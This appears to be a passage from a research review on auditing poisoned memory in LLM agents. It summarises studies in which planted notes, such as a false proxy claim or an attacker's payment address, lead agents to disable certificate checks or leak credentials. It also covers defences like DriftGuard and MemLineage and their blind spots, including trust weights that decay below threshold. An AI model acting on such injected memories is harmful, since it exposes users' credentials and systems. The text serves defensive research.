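A more detailed log wouldn't necessarily fill these gaps. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, separates what influenced a decision from what supports it. A false note can cause an action without supporting it, and a log of the agent's steps shows only that the note came before the action. None of the benchmarks the survey catalogues tests the complete chain of provenance, and it found few systems with logs that would reveal tampering. The survey may have missed some works because it collected them by following citations from 15 starting papers.

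### When the recorded source doesn't support the note

A note that cites a source can still mislead an auditor, because the source may not support the claim, or the support may be elsewhere. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, measured both problems in 400 notes that language models had written from long everyday conversations, with citations to the passages they used.

The cited passages were insufficient to support 42.5% of the notes in one collection and 51% in the other. Liu and Zhao then searched the conversation before each note for up to 12 additional relevant passages. These supplied the missing support for about 60% of the notes with insufficient citations in both collections. An auditor who deleted every note with an insufficient citation would therefore delete many that the earlier conversation supports.

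Between 17% and 21% of all the notes remained unsupported after the wider search. The search may have missed evidence for some of them.

Liu and Zhao count a note as supported only if the evidence covers its full meaning:

note m is supported by evidence E if E supports every part of m

The parts include facts, the connections between them, and their limits. The proxy note has at least four parts: the network has a proxy, the proxy checks the servers' certificates, the invoice program's traffic passes through the proxy, and the program can therefore safely skip its own check. An auditor might find good evidence for the first three but none for the last.

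One of the real notes shows how such a gap arises. In the conversation, a woman hoped to found a sports academy, and a separate passage described her friends as supportive. The note presented her as already building the academy with their support, but the conversation didn't show that she had started or that her friends were helping.

True facts can make a false combination harder to detect. In a controlled test, Liu and Zhao scattered plausible facts across several passages and asked Qwen3-30B-A3B whether the passages supported an invalid note. The model rejected 8.6% of the invalid notes when it judged each note as a whole and 11.4% when it checked each note's parts. When the team replaced the plausible facts with irrelevant passages, acceptance of invalid notes fell from 65–88% to 0–10%. This weakness could help an attacker who splits a false claim across several accurate notes.

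Giving an automatic checker more evidence or a longer checklist doesn't reliably help. Three models reviewed 391 of the real notes before storage and accepted 59% to 90% of the 78 that lacked support, depending on the model and the method. Adding earlier passages from the conversation helped them keep valid notes, but made two of the three accept more unsupported ones.

In another test, the team asked the models to confirm four extra true details. Acceptance of valid notes fell from 93.3% to 2.6% for Gemma-4-31B and from 97.4% to 35.5% for Llama-3.3-70B, while Qwen's rate hardly changed. A checker that examines every detail may reject valid notes because it has more chances to become uncertain.

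Later rewriting adds more errors. In the invoice project, for example, a plan to install a proxy could become a statement that the proxy exists. As Gemma repeatedly merged and rewrote its notes, the share of notes that changed a planned or uncertain event into a definite one, or made a similar change, rose from 15.8% to 78.1% by the fourth round. Other conditions also changed between rounds, so repetition may not explain the whole increase.

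The notes came from everyday conversations, so the exact rates may differ for coding agents. Language models supplied most of the reference labels, although human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample. More importantly, the method tests whether a note follows from what the agent read, which may itself be false.

The auditor can check the proxy claim by asking the network's administrator, or by connecting from the machine that runs the program and looking at who issued the certificate it receives. A certificate from the company's proxy would confirm that the proxy intercepts the traffic. It wouldn't justify turning off the program's certificate check, because the program can add the proxy's certificate to its trusted list instead.

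### Measuring what a note changed

The auditor next has to find the decisions that depended on the note. A record that the agent loaded the note doesn't prove that a decision depended on it. In Chen and colleagues' tests, agents retrieved the planted claim in an average of 76.1% of cases but adopted it in 53.7%.

A more direct test restores the situation just before a decision and runs the agent twice, once with the original note and once with a changed version. If the agent acts differently while everything else stays the same, the note probably caused the difference. *DriftGuard* uses this method to train a model that estimates a memory's effect before the agent acts.

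For each memory that an agent retrieved, a language model wrote a version that left out the suspected harmful content and kept the useful facts. The researchers then ran the rest of the task with the original memory and with the rewritten one, repeated the comparison three times and took the majority result. They recorded whether changing the memory altered the agent's next action, prevented a successful attack, prevented a policy violation or turned a failed task into a successful one.

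An example with an airline-booking agent illustrates the benefit of testing memories by changing them. The agent retrieved several memories, including a harmless one that looked suspicious by the usual measures, such as unusual wording. Another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address, and only changing that one stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials.

Repeating a task for every memory is too slow during normal use, so the team trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the four results from the user's request, the earlier steps and the retrieved memories. When a predicted risk exceeds a threshold, another model rewrites the memory before the agent uses it.

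The predictions are useful but far from precise. On MPBench, with GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent, only about 4% of retrieved memories changed its behaviour harmfully. When set to flag 10% of the harmless memories, *DriftGuard* found 55% of the harmful ones. Among 1,000 retrieved memories, it would flag about 23 of 41 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones. Claude Opus 5, given examples, found 40% at the same false-alarm rate. On two older benchmarks, *DriftGuard* found 67% and 73%.

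An auditor could use such a score to decide which notes to inspect first, but not which ones to delete. The system did much better as an automatic defence. Across nine combinations of attack and benchmark, it reduced the share of tasks in which attacks succeeded from 20–77% to 3–6%, and agents also completed more of the users' tasks. Rewriting a memory usually keeps its useful content, so rewriting a harmless one by mistake does less damage than deleting it. But when the team lowered the threshold until the system rewrote nearly everything, agents completed far fewer tasks.

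*DriftGuard* added an average of 1.5 seconds and 986 tokens per task, mostly for rewriting. Directly replaying the task for each memory took roughly 20 times as long. Building the training data still required such replays, so the method moves much of the computation to an earlier stage.

The method tests one note at a time, so it can give the wrong answer when several notes affect the same conclusion. Suppose two notes contain the proxy claim. Changing either one may have no effect because the agent still reads the other, so both appear harmless. If an unsafe conclusion requires three true notes, changing any of them may prevent it, so the test could flag all three as harmful.

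A causal effect also doesn't show that a note is false. The training labels count any meaningful change in the next action as drift, even if the outcome stays the same. If the rewriting model mistakenly removes a correct security rule, the agent's action may change and the rule may look harmful.

None of the benchmarks centred on coding. Anyone auditing a past coding decision would also need the old project files, tool results and model version. Version control can restore the files, but a transcript doesn't restore a supplier's server or a model its developer has withdrawn.

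Notes that matter only for rare tasks are also hard to audit. The invoice agent may need to write connection code only a few times a year, so it might not retrieve the proxy note during a month of ordinary tasks. The note would have done no harm in that time, but it could still be unsafe. To test it, the auditor could copy the project and ask an agent to add a new connection, once with the note and once without it. Chen and colleagues designed similar benchmark tasks, in which an ordinary request should lead the agent to the planted claim without mentioning it.

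### Deleting one note without losing others

An auditor who has found the false claim might ask the agent to remove it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 310 cases, 113 of which involved code or science. They combined two harnesses (OpenClaw and Hermes) with four memory systems and three models, for 24 configurations.

In each case, the agent first worked on a task that contained a planted claim. If it saved the claim, the team made two copies of its memory. They used one copy in a later task to see whether the claim caused harm. They asked the agent to check the other copy against the project's authoritative files, correct anything unsafe and keep the rest, without telling it which claim was false.

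The agents saved the claim in 84.2% of cases, and it caused the intended harm in 50.3% of all cases. A repair counted as complete only if the agent removed or corrected the claim and kept every useful note that the test required. The table divides the poisoned cases by result, averaged across the 24 configurations.

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases (%) |
|---|---|
| False claim gone, useful notes kept | 56.1 |
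| False claim gone, useful notes lost | 30.2 |
| False claim still active, useful notes kept | 6.4 |
| False claim still active, useful notes lost | 7.3 |

Repair was therefore incomplete in almost 44% of cases, and the most common reason was the loss of useful notes. Losing a useful note can be as harmful as a false memory. Liu and Zhao found that removing a correct note increased wrong answers by 93 to 99 percentage points on questions that depended on it. In the invoice project, a careless repair could delete the note that explains how to add the proxy's certificate to the trusted list. The next agent would get the same certificate error and might turn off the check again.

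Agents completely repaired 21% to 93% of poisoned cases, depending on the configuration. With A-MEM as the memory system, they repaired 88–93% in OpenClaw and 21–49% in Hermes. The models and memory system were the same, so much of the difference must come from the harness or its connection to the memory system, but the study doesn't show which.

The team ran each case only once per configuration. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged most of the results and was also one of the tested models, although its verdicts matched those of two human reviewers about 91% of the time. The paper says the model that helped write the cases was not tested, but it lists GPT-5.5 in both roles. That overlap may have helped GPT-5.5, which had the best repair rates in OpenClaw.

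An auditor can reduce the risk of losing notes by saving a copy of the memory before the repair and comparing it with the repaired version. The comparison should cover meaning as well as wording, because a rewritten note may have lost a date or a condition. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a payment procedure was valid only until 30 June. If the agent saves the procedure without the date, the temporary rule wrongly becomes permanent. Restoring the date would be a better repair than deleting the note.

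### Copies outside the note

Repairs are harder in practice than in the benchmark, where agents repaired the memory before the false claim had affected any later work. After several months, the proxy claim could also be in a session summary, another note, an instruction file and the invoice program.

Ding and colleagues argue that deleting a record should carry through to everything derived from it. They also want systems to link outside effects, such as a purchase, to the stored information that authorised them, which an auditor would otherwise have to search for.

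A search for the original sentence finds exact copies but may miss paraphrases. Some memory systems make cleanup harder by changing related notes automatically. When an agent adds a note to A-MEM, for example, a language model can revise the links and descriptions of similar notes. Deleting the new note doesn't necessarily reverse those revisions.

The claim often appears in code only as a setting that turns off the certificate check, so the auditor should search for the setting as well as the claim's wording, perhaps with scanners that can find disabled checks. Leaving the insecure code in place could undo the memory repair, since a later agent might read the code, infer that the project doesn't need certificate checks and save the claim again.

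Correcting the note and the code won't undo effects outside the project. If the invoice program has sent its password over connections without a certificate check, someone may have intercepted it, so the company would need to change the password.

### Blocking actions that descend from untrusted text

A provenance graph could spare the auditor some searching by recording which texts contributed to each note. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) adds such a graph to an agent's memory and uses it to block risky actions.

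Each memory entry has a cryptographic signature that identifies its writer, a trust level and a list of parents. The parents are the earlier entries that the agent had in its context when it wrote the new one. Each parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for its estimated influence. The levels run from 0 for trusted text to 3 for outside text, and a new entry takes the least trusted level among its influential parents:

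level(new entry) = max level(parent), over all parents with weight > τ

Here τ is the threshold for counting a parent as influential. Suppose the agent summarises an outsider's README and later writes the proxy note from the summary. If both weights are 0.9 and τ is 0.3, the summary and the note both inherit level 3. When the agent proposes a sensitive action because of the note, the system can refuse the action or ask the user.

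A signature alone wouldn't help here, as with the signed records that Srivastava and He proposed, because the agent did write the note. The system also keeps a permanent log. Deleting an entry adds a marker and leaves the original record in place, so an auditor can see the deletion.

Ouyang and Hou first tested the system against three attacks, using scripted agents. All three attacks succeeded without a defence, two succeeded against signatures alone, and none succeeded against the full system. These tests show that the rules work as designed, but they don't measure how often a real model would follow an attack.

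The tests with real models were small. In one workflow, GPT-5.3-codex took the planted action in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none of 20 with the graph. In another, where the team told the agent to trust records returned by its tools, attacks on six banking tasks all succeeded without a defence and all failed with the graph.

Blocking the attack didn't always help the user. In the banking test, the agent completed only two of the six tasks with simple refusal, the same number as without a defence. It completed four when the system replaced the attacker's payment details with details from a trusted bill.

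A scripted comparison tested rules on 13 legitimate actions in contexts that mixed trusted and untrusted text. A broad rule that blocked any sensitive action when the context contained untrusted text allowed none of them. A more precise rule that checked the source of each important value, such as the recipient of a payment, allowed nine and kept out all 13 of the attackers' values.

The more precise rule would be hard to apply to coding. A bank transfer has a few separate values, but an edit to a program is a block of text that may combine the user's request, existing code and several web pages. Ouyang and Hou count writing to files as a sensitive action. If a coding agent had to refuse every edit that drew on outside text, it could hardly use public documentation. A narrower rule might allow ordinary edits but require the user's approval to turn off a certificate check. Someone would then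 have to identify in advance every setting that needs approval.

The graph can also lose an untrusted source. If no parent's weight exceeds the threshold, the system treats the new entry as trusted. In one scripted example, the weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% with each rewrite. The fifth weight is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 0.22, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the final note no longer counts as untrusted. An agent could also fail to record the parent.

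A stricter setting blocks sensitive actions that rely on notes without parents, but it also blocked a legitimate reminder that the user had saved directly. The signature and graph operations each take less than a millisecond, although estimating the weights with a language model adds a call for every new note.

### A trusted source that is wrong

The labels in a provenance graph identify a claim's source but don't establish whether the claim is true. Suppose the company's network administrator wrote the proxy sentence in an official guide, and the company later removed the proxy. The note would still descend from a trusted source, so *MemLineage* would let the agent act on it. Ouyang and Hou didn't test trusted sources that contain false or outdated claims.

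Their repair method could even spread such an error, because it replaces an untrusted value with one from a trusted source. If the trusted bill has the wrong account number, the system could overwrite a correct number with it. An outsider's accurate warning about a flaw would keep its untrusted label after somebody confirmed it, unless the system recorded the confirmation as new evidence.

The auditor can use the label to decide how much checking a claim needs before an agent acts on it. Claims about changing conditions, such as a company's network, should also have a date and a way to recheck them, even when the source is trusted.

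### A record of each change in belief

In the position paper *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should keep explicit records of what they come to believe and why.

Each record would contain the strength of the belief, its uncertainty, the evidence for it, the reliability of the source, and a score for how easily manipulation could change it. The system would check each proposed change before storing it and could reject one that would have a large effect but had little evidence to support it.

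For the proxy claim, such a record might show that the agent went from no view to high confidence after reading one sentence by an unknown contributor. The auditor would see immediately that nobody had checked the network. The proposal also covers agents that repeat each other. If three agents learned the claim from the same README, their agreement would count as one source.

Li and colleagues tested a prototype on two existing benchmarks. On 1,013 cases of deception with images and text, the share of unsafe responses fell from 67.9% to 8.2%, while the system wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks through tools and memory, agents chose the attacker's tool in 6.5% of cases without the defence and never with it. The paper's other results come from simulations in which the researchers chose the assumptions about belief changes.

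These results show that the checks can block some attacks, but not that the records help an auditor. A language model interprets the incoming text and proposes the changes, so a record could contain a plausible reason that had little to do with the agent's decision. The manipulation score is also better suited to emotional persuasion than to a dry technical sentence about a proxy.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra layer could accumulate errors and block legitimate changes. They also warn that estimating how easily a user's beliefs can change could threaten the user's privacy or help someone manipulate them. A coding agent could avoid much of that danger by recording only claims about the project.

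Researchers could test the proposal as an audit tool by planting false notes in a project, then giving one group of auditors ordinary logs and another group the belief records. They could then compare how many false notes, affected decisions and remaining copies each group found, and how many sound notes each removed.
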